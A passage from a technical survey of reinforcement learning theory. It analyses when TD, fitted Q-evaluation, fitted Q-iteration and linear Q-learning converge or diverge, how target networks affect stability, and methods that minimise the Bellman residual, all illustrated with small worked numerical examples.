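With $t=1$ the partial fit is TD, and as $t$ grows its preconditioner $M$ approaches that of FQE, provided $\alpha$ is not too large. With one parameter, each round multiplies the error by $1-MA$. In the two-state counterexample at $\gamma=0.9$, $A$ is −0.2 and $M$ is positive for all three methods. The factor is 1.02 for TD with $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.08 for FQE. No usable step size or target-network period brings this factor below 1, because every method moves $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

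FQE fails for a different reason in the one-parameter example from the first section, where the next feature was −2. There $A$ is 2.8, so every method moves the parameter in the right direction, but a full fit overshoots, which is why TD converged and FQE did not. Wu and colleagues construct a similar case with three state-action pairs, two features and $\gamma=0.8$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.094 and 0.010, so TD converges with a small step size. The spectral radius for FQE is 1.011 and comes from a negative eigenvalue, so the error alternates in sign as it slowly grows.

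In their example of the opposite case, the eigenvalues of $A$ are complex with a slightly negative real part, and TD's iterates spiral outwards for every step size. FQE rescales the features through $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}$ and converges, with a spectral radius of 0.946.

Adding a feature to the two-state counterexample produces the same contrast. State 1 now has features $(1,0)$ and state 2 has features $(2,1)$. The class contains every function of the state, so it is complete, and FQE reproduces exact value iteration. But with equal shares and $\gamma=0.9$, the eigenvalues of $A$ have real part −0.075, so TD still diverges. Completeness prevents divergence when a method fits its targets fully, but not when it takes only a single gradient step. Wu and colleagues prove that TD converges if the feature vectors of different state-action pairs are orthogonal, as they are in a table.

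TD and FQE converge or diverge together if $A$ is invertible, no off-diagonal entry of $A$ is positive, and neither $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}$ nor $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ has a negative entry. The original counterexample meets these conditions, which is why both methods diverge there.

If TD converges for small step sizes, then so does a partial fit with any fixed $t$, but the largest step size for which it converges may shrink towards zero as $t$ grows. If FQE converges and $A$ is invertible, then for any step size below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$, partial fits converge once $t$ is large enough. Keeping a target network frozen for longer therefore stabilises a linear method when FQE is stable, but can destabilise it when only TD is stable.

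If some features are linear combinations of others, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is singular, and the partial-fit preconditioner grows in proportion to $\alpha t$ in the redundant directions. Wu and colleagues show that taking more steps per target can then make the iteration diverge faster, unless the learner also reduces the step size.

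## What the maximum over actions changes

For a fixed policy and a linear class, one matrix determines whether fitted iteration converges. Control has no such matrix, because its targets contain $\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta$, and the action that attains the maximum depends on $\theta$. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the greedy policy for $\theta$, and let $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^{\pi}$ be the matrix $\mathbb E[\phi\phi'^\top]$ when $\pi$ chooses the next action. With unlimited data, FQI computes

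$$\theta_{k+1}=\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\big(b+\gamma\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^{\pi_{\theta_k}}\theta_k\big).$$

While the greedy policy stays the same, the update is the linear recursion of FQE. When the estimate crosses a point where two actions tie, the matrix in the recursion changes. The update is therefore piecewise linear, with at most one piece for each deterministic policy.

A fixed point of FQI solves the projected Bellman optimality equation, $f=\Pi_\mu T^*f$. One way to find the solutions is to guess a policy, solve the linear system for that policy as in LSTD, and check that the policy is greedy with respect to the resulting $f$. Several policies may pass this check, or none may.

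### One state, two actions and one parameter

Suppose a problem has a single state and two actions, 1 and 2, with rewards −0.8 and 0.2, and let $\gamma=0.9$. Always taking action 2 has value $0.2/0.1=2$, and taking action 1 once before switching to action 2 has value $-0.8+0.9\times2=1$. Let the feature be 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. The class contains the functions $(\theta,2\theta)$, and $\theta=1$ represents $Q^*=(1,2)$ exactly.

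If the data contain both actions equally often, then $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}=2.5$ and $b=-0.2$. The greedy action is action 2 for positive $\theta$ and action 1 for negative $\theta$, so FQI with unlimited data replaces $\theta$ with

$$\theta'=\begin{cases}-0.08+1.08\,\theta & \text{if }\theta\ge0,\\ -0.08+0.54\,\theta & \text{if }\theta<0.\end{cases}$$

Each piece has a fixed point in its own range, one at $\theta=1$ and the other at $\theta\approx-0.174$. As in policy evaluation, realizability guarantees that the true value function solves the projected equation, but it does not rule out other solutions. In policy evaluation, a second solution required a singular matrix. Here the projected equation has two solutions even though the linear systems for both policies are non-singular.

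FQI reaches the wrong fixed point. Near $\theta=1$, the error grows by 8 per cent per round, as in the two-state counterexample of the previous section. Starting from 0.9, the estimate becomes negative after 30 rounds and then converges to −0.174. Starting from zero, it goes straight to −0.174, and starting from 1.1, it grows without bound. At −0.174, the greedy policy always takes action 1, which is worth −8 instead of 2.

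If both actions earn 1 instead, the constant −0.08 becomes 0.6. The fixed points of the two pieces are then −7.5 and 1.30. Each lies outside the interval where its piece applies, so the projected equation has no solution and FQI diverges from every start. The class cannot represent the true values, which are 10 for both actions.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that the same outcomes arise in general for one non-negative feature and data from a fixed policy: one stable solution, two solutions of which one is unstable, or none. (Their proposition swaps the signs that separate the last two cases, as their formula for the expected update shows.) In one of their examples, changing one cost coefficient from 10 to −10 reduces the number of solutions from two to zero.

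### When the learner collects its own data

A learner that acts on its estimates also changes the data distribution. In the one-state example, suppose each round uses fresh data from the current greedy policy. For positive $\theta$ the data contain only action 2, and the update $\theta'=0.1+0.9\,\theta$ converges to the correct value of 1. For negative $\theta$ the data contain only action 1, and the update $\theta'=-0.8+0.9\,\theta$ converges to −8.

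Both solutions are now stable. At $\theta=-8$, the estimate for action 1 is exactly right for a policy that always takes action 1. The estimate for action 2 is −16. Taking action 2 once would be worth −7, but the learner never tries it. Occasional random actions do not remove this solution. If the learner acts at random a tenth of the time, the solution moves to about −3.6, and its greedy policy is still wrong.

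Mehta and Meyn construct a larger example of the same kind, with two states, two actions, two features and $\gamma=0.75$. They minimise costs, so the maximum in the Bellman operator becomes a minimum. Feature 1 is $Q^*$ itself, so the parameters $(1,0)$ represent it exactly. Feature 2 is the optimal cost function of a problem with the same transitions but different costs.

| State, action | Cost | Altered cost | Feature 1 ($Q^*$) | Feature 2 |
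|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

The paper prints 3.56 for the first entry of feature 2, but the Bellman equation gives 6.56. The optimal policy takes action 1 in both states. The greedy policy for the parameters $(0,1)$ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and the altered costs equal the true costs only at these two state-action pairs. On data from this policy, feature 2 satisfies the true Bellman equation, so $(0,1)$ solves the projected equation. Starting from state 0, this policy has a cost of 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

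Mehta and Meyn prove that both solutions are locally stable when the learner follows a slightly randomised greedy policy. They ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two, chosen so that about half the runs would end near each. Since a single run may end at the wrong solution, they suggest running it several times and keeping the parameters whose policy performs best.

With purely random actions, the wrong solution in their example disappears and Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ from every starting point. In the one-state example, random actions instead make the correct solution unstable. So neither random nor greedy data guarantees convergence to $Q^*$ in general, even if $Q^*$ is realizable.

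The amount of exploration can also determine how many solutions there are. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, study a one-state problem with rewards of 0.5 and 0.48 and $\gamma=0.99$. An $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, which usually takes the greedy action and otherwise explores, chooses both the actions in the data and the next action in the target. The projected equation has no solution, one or several, depending on $\varepsilon$. There can be no solution because the policy changes abruptly when two actions tie, so the expected update can jump past zero. In another example, a solution with the optimal policy exists only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.1, and it is unstable, so Q-learning cannot converge to it.

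### Bounded estimates that may not converge

For about three decades, nobody knew whether Q-learning with linear functions could be kept from diverging without modifying its update. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that a suitable exploration policy is enough. The main idea is that nearly greedy data resemble the on-policy data under which TD learning is stable.

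The expected update moves $\theta$ in the direction $b-(\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}-\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^{\pi_\theta})\theta$. Its inner product with $\theta$ shows whether the parameter vector grows or shrinks. With $f=\phi^\top\theta$, this product is

$$\theta^\top b-\|f\|_{2,\mu}^2+\gamma\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,a)\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big].$$

If $\mu$ is the stationary distribution of the greedy policy, the maximum equals $f$ at the next state-action pair in the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last expectation is at most $\|f\|_{2,\mu}^2$, so the whole expression is at most $\theta^\top b-(1-\gamma)\|f\|_{2,\mu}^2$. If the data cover every direction of the features, the negative term grows quadratically in $\theta$ while the reward term grows only linearly, so large parameters shrink.

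An exactly greedy policy may not cover every direction, and it changes abruptly when actions tie. Meyn uses a smooth approximation with some random exploration. In the version used by Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp(\kappa_\theta\,\phi(s,a)^\top\theta)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\kappa_\theta\,\phi(s,a')^\top\theta)},\qquad \kappa_\theta=\frac{\kappa_0}{\max(1,\|\theta\|_2)}.$$

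Dividing by $\|\theta\|_2$ makes the temperature adaptive. When $\|\theta\|_2$ is large, the policy depends only on the direction of $\theta$, so a small change in $\theta$ cannot cause a disproportionately large change in the expected update.

Meyn proves that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and large enough $\kappa_0$, the parameters eventually stay below a fixed bound with probability one, whatever their starting values. The projected equation with data from this policy also has at least one solution. To prove this, Meyn shows that a small step along the expected update maps a large convex set into itself, then applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The limit on $\varepsilon$ matters because, in the one-state example with very large $\kappa_0$, estimates above 1 move back towards 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds.

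Liu and colleagues add a rate. With step sizes $\alpha/(t+t_0)$ and large enough $t_0$, they show that after some initial period

$$\mathbb E\|\theta_t\|_2^2\le\frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{B_2\alpha}}\,\|\theta_0\|_2^2+B_3 ,$$

where the constants depend on the problem. If the step sizes decrease more slowly, the influence of the starting point fades faster than any power of $t$. The theorem covers data from a single trajectory and needs neither Bellman completeness nor a target network. It does require that a uniformly random policy can reach every state from every other without being locked into a fixed cycle.

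The term $B_3$ does not shrink with more data. It bounds the size of the parameters, not their distance from $Q^*$ or even from a solution of the projected equation. In the one-state example, a run that settles near −8 is consistent with both theorems. For tabular Q-learning, however, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error goes to zero.

Convergence is known only for a single parameter, where Mehta and Meyn prove that the estimates approach one of finitely many solutions, possibly a different one in each run. With two parameters, existing theory does not rule out that the estimates cycle forever. The boundedness results also require the learner to choose its own actions, so they do not apply to FQI on a fixed dataset.

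### Conditions that cover every greedy policy

With fixed data, a convergence guarantee has to cover all the greedy policies that may arise. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gave an early condition for linear Q-learning. Let $\Sigma^*(\theta)$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ when the states come from the data but the actions are greedy for $\theta$. The condition requires $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ to exceed $2\gamma^2\Sigma^*(\theta)$ by a fixed proportion in every direction and for every $\theta$.

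Melo and colleagues expect this condition to hold rarely. If the features of all actions have the same length, both matrices have the same trace, so the condition requires $\gamma<1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. It then fails at $\gamma=0.9$ even with a tabular representation, where Q-learning is known to converge.

Lim and Lee give a condition that does cover the tabular case. For every greedy policy $\pi$, each diagonal entry of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}-\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^\pi$ must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, by a margin that does not depend on the policy. The projected equation then has exactly one solution, and linear Q-learning with independent samples and suitably decreasing step sizes converges to it. If $Q^*$ is realizable, that solution is $Q^*$. The condition is harder to satisfy with more features, because each row has more entries. A large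 enough penalty on the parameters always makes the condition hold, but it changes the solution.

A more general approach comes from switching systems, which apply one of several matrices at each step. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, start from a simple property of the maximum. For two functions $f$ and $g$, the difference $\max_{a'}f-\max_{a'}g$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $f-g$ over the actions. It therefore equals an average of $f-g$ under some choice of action probabilities. After one expected update, the difference between two parameter vectors is the old difference multiplied by the matrix of some policy $\pi$:

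$$\gamma\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^\pi\ \text{ for FQI},\qquad I-\alpha\big(\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}-\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^\pi\big)\ \text{ for Q-learning}.$$

The policy may change from step to step and may be random. A random policy's matrix is an average of the matrices of deterministic policies, so we only need to study that finite set of matrices.

Requiring each matrix to have a spectral radius below 1 is not enough, because products of different matrices can grow. Consider

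$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have a spectral radius of 0.5, so repeating either one shrinks every vector to zero. But the product $B_1B_2$ has an eigenvalue of 1.457, so alternating between them can increase a vector by 46 per cent every two steps. The joint spectral radius measures this worst case. Let $g_k$ be the largest norm of any product of $k$ matrices from a set $\mathcal H$, where a matrix may appear more than once. Then

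$$\rho(\mathcal H)=\lim_{k\to\infty}g_k^{1/k}.$$

For $B_1$ and $B_2$ it is $\sqrt{1.457}\approx1.207$. No sequence can grow faster, because neither matrix stretches any vector by more than that factor.

If the joint spectral radius is below 1, every matrix in the set is a contraction in a common norm. By Banach's theorem, the projected equation then has a unique solution, and the iteration converges to it geometrically from any start, whatever the order of the greedy policies. If $Q^*$ is realizable, the limit is $Q^*$. For Q-learning with independent samples and a small constant step size $\alpha$, Lee and Lim bound the remaining expected error by a term proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$.

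The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Lee and Lim's examples, a single state has two actions with features 1 and −2, all rewards are zero, and 90% of the data are for the action with feature 1. With $\gamma=\alpha=0.9$, the expected Q-learning update multiplies positive $\theta$ by 0.397 and negative $\theta$ by −1.304. The joint spectral radius is therefore 1.304, but the iteration always converges because the factor −1.304 applies at most once. It makes a negative $\theta$ positive, and $\theta$ then shrinks towards zero.

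Checking the condition requires the transition probabilities and, in principle, the matrices of all deterministic policies. Lee and Lim verify it for a problem with three states and two actions, which has eight such policies. A problem with twenty states and four actions has about a trillion.

### Target updates with linear features

FQI and Q-learning have the same fixed points, but their joint spectral radii can lie on opposite sides of 1. If $\hat\theta$ is the parameter that a full FQI fit would return from $\theta$, the expected Q-learning update is

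$$\theta+\alpha\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}(\hat\theta-\theta).$$

As in policy evaluation, a small step can avoid the overshoot of a full fit, but multiplying by $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ can also turn the step in a harmful direction, so either method can converge where the other diverges. Lim and Lee give examples of both cases with at least two actions, where the eigenvalues of one policy's matrix no longer determine whether the methods converge.

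A target network connects the two methods. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* analyses the expected updates when the learner copies its parameters into the target every $m$ steps. Writing $A_\pi=\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}^\pi$ for the FQI matrix of a policy, the matrix for a whole period is

$$A_\pi+(I-\alpha\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}})^m(I-A_\pi).$$

For $m=1$ this is the Q-learning matrix. If $\alpha$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$, the second term vanishes as $m$ grows, leaving the FQI matrix. A joint spectral radius below 1 for FQI therefore guarantees convergence for every sufficiently long period, while a joint spectral radius below 1 for Q-learning guarantees it only for $m=1$. At intermediate periods, the joint spectral radius can be 1 or more even when it is below 1 for both Q-learning and FQI, and it can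 be below 1 even when it is 1 or more for both.

A target network can help in the example with features 1 and −2. FQI has factors of 0.485 and −0.969 there, so its joint spectral radius is below 1, whereas that of Q-learning is 1.304. Holding the target fixed for two steps lowers the radius to 0.912, and it stays below 1 for every longer period. In the one-state example with features 1 and 2 and equal data, the error around $\theta=1$ grows under both Q-learning and FQI, and for any $\alpha$ in the allowed range it also grows for every target period $m$ in between.

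Soft updates replace the target parameters $\bar\theta$ with $(1-\beta)\bar\theta+\beta\theta$ after every step. With the same limit on $\alpha$, a joint spectral radius below 1 for FQI guarantees convergence for every sufficiently small positive $\beta$. The guarantee excludes $\beta=0$, where the target never moves. A joint spectral radius below 1 for Q-learning guarantees convergence for $\beta$ close to 1, but only if the target update uses the new parameters. If it uses the parameters from before the step, the target lags by one step even at $\beta=1$, so this version needs a separate check.

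In every case that passes the test, the limit solves the projected equation exactly. Holding the target fixed can still slow learning. If every table entry updates at every step, a period of $m$ steps with a fixed target multiplies the error by $\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)^m$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=10$, this factor is 0.935, compared with 0.904 for ten steps of ordinary Q-learning.

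## Minimising the Bellman error directly

Fitted iteration solves a new regression problem in every round, and a good fit in one round need not bring the estimate closer to the true values. Bellman residual minimisation replaces the sequence of problems with a single loss, the mean squared Bellman error under the data distribution:

$$\mathcal E(f)=\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2 .$$

This loss is never negative, and it is zero at the true value function $Q$. So if $F$ contains $Q$, then $Q$ minimises the loss, and it is the only minimiser if the data cover every state-action pair.

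### A loss that gradient descent can follow

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed gradient descent on this loss. Let $\bar f(s')$ be the estimated value of the next state, which is the average of $f(s',\cdot)$ under $\pi$ for policy evaluation and its maximum for control. If $\delta=f(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar f(s')$ is the temporal-difference error of one transition, the residual-gradient update is

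$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\delta\,\big(\nabla f(s,a)-\gamma\nabla\bar f(s')\big).$$

TD learning leaves out the second gradient because it treats the target as fixed. Its update is therefore not the gradient of any known objective, as *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) points out. For linear functions, the expected TD update moves $\theta$ in the direction $b-A\theta$, which is a gradient only if the matrix $A$ is symmetric, and it usually isn't. TD therefore has no loss that must fall at every step, and its parameters can grow without limit. Exact gradient descent on $\mathcal E$ lowers the loss at every step if the steps are small enough. In a finite problem with full coverage, a bounded Bellman error also keeps the value error bounded, so the estimates cannot grow without limit.

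In the two-state counterexample, the estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and the Bellman update is $2\gamma\theta$ in both states. With equal shares of data, the loss is

$$\mathcal E=\tfrac12\big[(1-2\gamma)^2+4(1-\gamma)^2\big]\,\theta^2 .$$

The bracket is positive for every discount factor, so the only minimiser is the correct parameter, $\theta=0$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the expected residual-gradient update multiplies $\theta$ by 0.966, compared with 1.02 for TD.

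The loss also distinguishes rewards of −2 and 1 from zero rewards at $\gamma=5/6$, where LSTD could not because both produced the same averages. With rewards of −2 and 1, the two Bellman errors are $2-\tfrac23\theta$ and $\tfrac13\theta-1$, which are both zero only at the correct value, $\theta=3$. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, studied this example with arbitrary rewards, most of which make the class unrealizable. Scherrer found that residual minimisation had a smaller value error than the LSTD solution for every choice of rewards and discount factor.

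However, gradient descent on the Bellman error can be slow. Consider a single state that always returns to itself, with reward 0 and estimate $\theta$. A TD step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)$, while a residual-gradient step multiplies it by $1-\alpha(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, halving the error takes 69 TD steps and 693 residual-gradient steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, residual gradient takes about 100 times as many steps as TD.

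### The double-sampling problem

The Bellman error contains an expectation over next states, but a dataset usually contains only one next state for each state-action pair. The obvious estimate of the loss is the average of $\delta^2$. If rewards are deterministic, its expected value is

$$\mathbb E[\delta^2]=\mathcal E(f)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar f(s')\mid s,a)\big].$$

This variance term depends on $f$, unlike the one in FQI's regression loss, so minimising the sum favours functions that assign similar values to the possible next states.

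A small example shows the effect. State A leads to B or C with equal probability and reward 0. B then ends the episode with reward 1, and C ends it with reward 0. There is one action in each state and no discounting, so the true values are 0.5, 1 and 0. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the estimates. The expected sum of squared temporal-difference errors over an episode is

$$\tfrac12(a-b)^2+\tfrac12(a-c)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2+\tfrac12c^2 .$$

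Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a=(b+c)/2$, $b=(a+1)/2$ and $c=a/2$, so the minimiser is $a=0.5$, $b=0.75$ and $c=0.25$.

| | A | B | C | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimiser | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The wrong values have half the loss of the true ones. More data or a richer class can't help, because the data are already unlimited and the class contains every function of the state. FQE finds the true values in two rounds on the same data.

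The error comes from the residual-gradient update. After a transition from A to B, the update correctly raises the estimate at A towards the estimate at B, but it also lowers the estimate at B towards the estimate at A. An agent that relied on these estimates would accept a guaranteed reward of 0.8 instead of entering B, which is worth 1.

### Removing the variance

Baird's solution is to draw two independent next states, $s'_1$ and $s'_2$, from the same state-action pair and multiply their temporal-difference errors instead of squaring one of them. The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. In the example, two draws from A give BB or CC with probability one quarter each and one of each state with probability one half. The expected product is

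$$\tfrac14(a-b)^2+\tfrac14(a-c)^2+\tfrac12(a-b)(a-c)=\Big(a-\frac{b+c}{2}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is exactly the squared Bellman error at A. This method needs no auxiliary function class, but Jiang and Xie point out that it requires a simulator. A fixed dataset with continuous states rarely contains the same pair twice.

If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and one next state is enough. This holds for text generation, because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model with a residual loss that measures consistency over a whole response instead of at each token. The method uses one response per prompt and no separate value network. Double sampling is unnecessary here because appending a token adds no transition noise, although the paper credits the whole-response loss with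 avoiding it.

For random transitions and a fixed dataset, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed in 2008 to estimate the variance and subtract it. Let $y_f=r+\gamma\bar f(s')$ be the target that $f$ generates. An auxiliary function $g$ from a class $G$ tries to predict this target, and the corrected loss is

$$\max_{g\in G}\ \mathbb E\big[(f(s,a)-y_f)^2-(g(s,a)-y_f)^2\big]=\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2-\min_{g\in G}\|g-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2 .$$

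Both squares on the left contain the same variance, so it cancels. In the example, the best prediction at A is $(b+c)/2$, and its remaining error is $(b-c)^2/4$. Subtracting this from the original loss leaves

$$\Big(a-\frac{b+c}{2}\Big)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2+\tfrac12c^2 ,$$

which is zero only at the true values.

The correction is exact when $G$ contains $Tf$ for every $f\in F$. This condition is the two-class form of Bellman completeness, the assumption that minimising the Bellman error directly seemed to avoid. If $G$ does not contain $Tf$, the corrected loss is too low by the squared distance from $Tf$ to $G$. Minimising this loss may then select a function $f$ only because $G$ approximates $Tf$ poorly.

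Another approach removes the square before taking the expectation. For any number $x$, the largest value of $2hx-h^2$ over all $h$ is $x^2$, and it occurs at $h=x$. Applying this to the Bellman error at each state-action pair gives

$$\mathcal E(f)=\max_h\ \mathbb E\big[2h(s,a)\,(f(s,a)-y_f)-h(s,a)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $h$, the random target now appears only linearly, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate. The auxiliary class must contain the Bellman error $f-Tf$ rather than the update $Tf$. This is only a difference in parametrisation, because substituting $h=f-g$ turns this expression into that of Antos and colleagues for each transition.

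In *SBEED* (2017), Dai, Shaw and colleagues combined the dual form with a smoothed Bellman operator for control. Their algorithm learns a value function and a policy together while the auxiliary function tracks the Bellman error. It accepts any differentiable function class, and they describe its convergence guarantee as the first for general nonlinear approximation. *Sharp Analysis of Smoothed Bellman Error Embedding* (2020) improved the guarantees for a fixed dataset. It also showed that the objective does not become the minimax loss for control as the smoothing goes to zero.

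Dropping the term $h^2$ gives a loss that is linear in the Bellman error. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses this loss to look for a value function whose Bellman error averages to zero under every weighting $h$ in a class of critics. Single transitions are again enough to estimate the average. However, a nonzero Bellman error goes undetected if it averages to zero under every critic in the class, so the result depends on how rich the class is.

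### When one class plays both roles

The simplest choice of auxiliary class is $G=F$. Under Bellman completeness the corrected loss then equals the true squared Bellman error. Without completeness it can be much smaller. For a linear class, $f-\Pi_\mu Tf$ lies in $F$ and the remainder $\Pi_\mu Tf-Tf$ is orthogonal to $F$, so Pythagoras's theorem gives an identity that Scherrer highlights:

$$\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2=\|f-\Pi_\mu Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2+\|\Pi_\mu Tf-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2 .$$

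When $G=F$, the correction subtracts exactly the last term, so the corrected loss is $\|f-\Pi_\mu Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2$, the squared distance from $f$ to its projected update. It excludes any part of the Bellman error that $F$ cannot represent.

In the two-state counterexample with equal shares, the corrected loss is $2.5\,(1-1.2\gamma)^2\theta^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is $0.016\,\theta^2$, less than 5 per cent of the squared Bellman error of $0.34\,\theta^2$. At $\gamma=5/6$ it is zero for every $\theta$, so minimising it does not determine $\theta$, as with LSTD. For a linear class and a fixed policy, minimising the corrected loss is the same as solving the LSTD equation whenever that equation has a solution.

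Zanette uses the fact that any fixed point of fitted iteration minimises the corrected loss on the same data. Minimising the loss directly instead of iterating can prevent divergence, but it cannot rule out a false fixed point. In the one-state control problem with rewards −0.8 and 0.2, FQI has fixed points at the correct parameter, $\theta=1$, and at $\theta=-0.174$. The corrected loss is zero at both, although the true mean squared Bellman error at $\theta=-0.174$ is 0.38. Nonlinear classes have the same problem. With the class $\{(1,1),(5,5)\}$ and three quarters of the data from state A, FQI can stay at $(5,5)$ forever, and the corrected loss is zero there too.

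A larger auxiliary class detects more of the Bellman error. In the one-state problem, if $g$ can take any two values for the two actions while $f$ keeps its single parameter, the false solution has a loss of 0.38 and the correct one has a loss of zero. However, a larger $G$ requires more data. If $G=F$ and completeness does not hold, guarantees on the true Bellman error require other conditions on how $F$ relates to its updates.

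### Convex for a fixed policy, but not for control

For linear policy evaluation, the Bellman error is linear in the parameters. Let $\psi=\phi-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\phi'\mid s,a]$, where $\phi'$ is the feature vector of the next pair. The loss is

$$\mathcal E(\theta)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(\psi^\top\theta-r)^2\big],$$

which is an ordinary least-squares regression of the reward on $\psi$. It is a convex quadratic, so gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches its minimum from any start. The minimiser is unique if the features are linearly independent and the data cover every state-action pair, since no non-zero function equals $\gamma$ times its own expected next value everywhere.

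At the minimum, the Bellman error averages to zero when weighted by $\psi$. The LSTD solution instead makes it average to zero when weighted by $\phi$. Scherrer shows that both solutions are projections of the true value function onto the linear class along different directions.

Control is harder because of the maximum in the Bellman operator. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) studies half the sum of squared Bellman errors over all state-action pairs, for a linear class with a known model. This loss is quadratic wherever one policy remains greedy, but its slope can jump where the greedy policy changes, which makes it nonsmooth and generally nonconvex.

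The one-state problem shows both effects. Its features are 1 and 2, and $\gamma=0.9$. With equal data from the two actions,

$$\mathcal E(\theta)=\begin{cases}0.34\,(\theta-1)^2 & \text{if }\theta\ge0,\\ \tfrac12\big[(0.8+0.1\,\theta)^2+(1.1\,\theta-0.2)^2\big] & \text{if }\theta<0.\end{cases}$$

The slope of the loss drops from −0.14 just left of $\theta=0$ to −0.68 just right of it, so the loss is not convex. It still falls steadily towards $\theta=1$ from both sides, so gradient descent with small steps finds the correct solution from any starting point, which FQI does not do on the same data.

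This success depends on the data distribution. If 90 per cent of the data come from action 1, the loss has a second local minimum at $\theta\approx-0.385$, where the greedy policy is again the wrong one, always taking action 1. Gradient descent from a negative start stops there, even though the class contains $Q^*$, the data cover both actions and the gradients are exact. Such a false minimum exists whenever action 1 makes up more than about 73 per cent of the data. The loss there is 0.56 rather than zero, so a learner that can measure the loss can detect the failure and restart elsewhere.

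Lee and Yang prove convergence only to stationary points, which include false minima of this kind. The gradient does not exist at a kink, so their algorithm finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients from the adjoining regions and steps in the opposite direction. A line search sets the step size. The iterates have at least one limit point, and every limit point is stationary. In the tabular case the only stationary point is $Q^*$, and the whole sequence converges to it, though typically more slowly than value iteration.

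They also bound the value error of a global minimiser. In the maximum norm it is at most

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\sqrt{|S||A|}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the Euclidean distance from $Q^*$ to the linear class, where $|S||A|$ is the number of state-action pairs. Under realizability this distance is zero and the minimiser is $Q^*$. Otherwise the factor can be large. For 100 pairs and $\gamma=0.9$, it is 190.

A small maximum Bellman error gives a better guarantee for the greedy policy than a small value error. Suppose the Bellman error of $f$ is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and let $\pi$ be greedy for $f$. Then $T^*f=T^\pi f$, so $f$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of both $Q^*$ and $Q^\pi$, and the value of $\pi$ is within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. Bounding the value error first and then the loss from acting greedily would give $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a hundred times larger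 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Softening the maximum

To make the loss smooth, Lee and Yang also replace the maximum over actions with

$$\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\big(f(s',a')/\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda>0$ is a temperature. This exceeds the maximum by at most $\lambda\ln|A|$, so the fixed point of the softened operator exceeds $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma\lambda\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the difference is at most 0.125.

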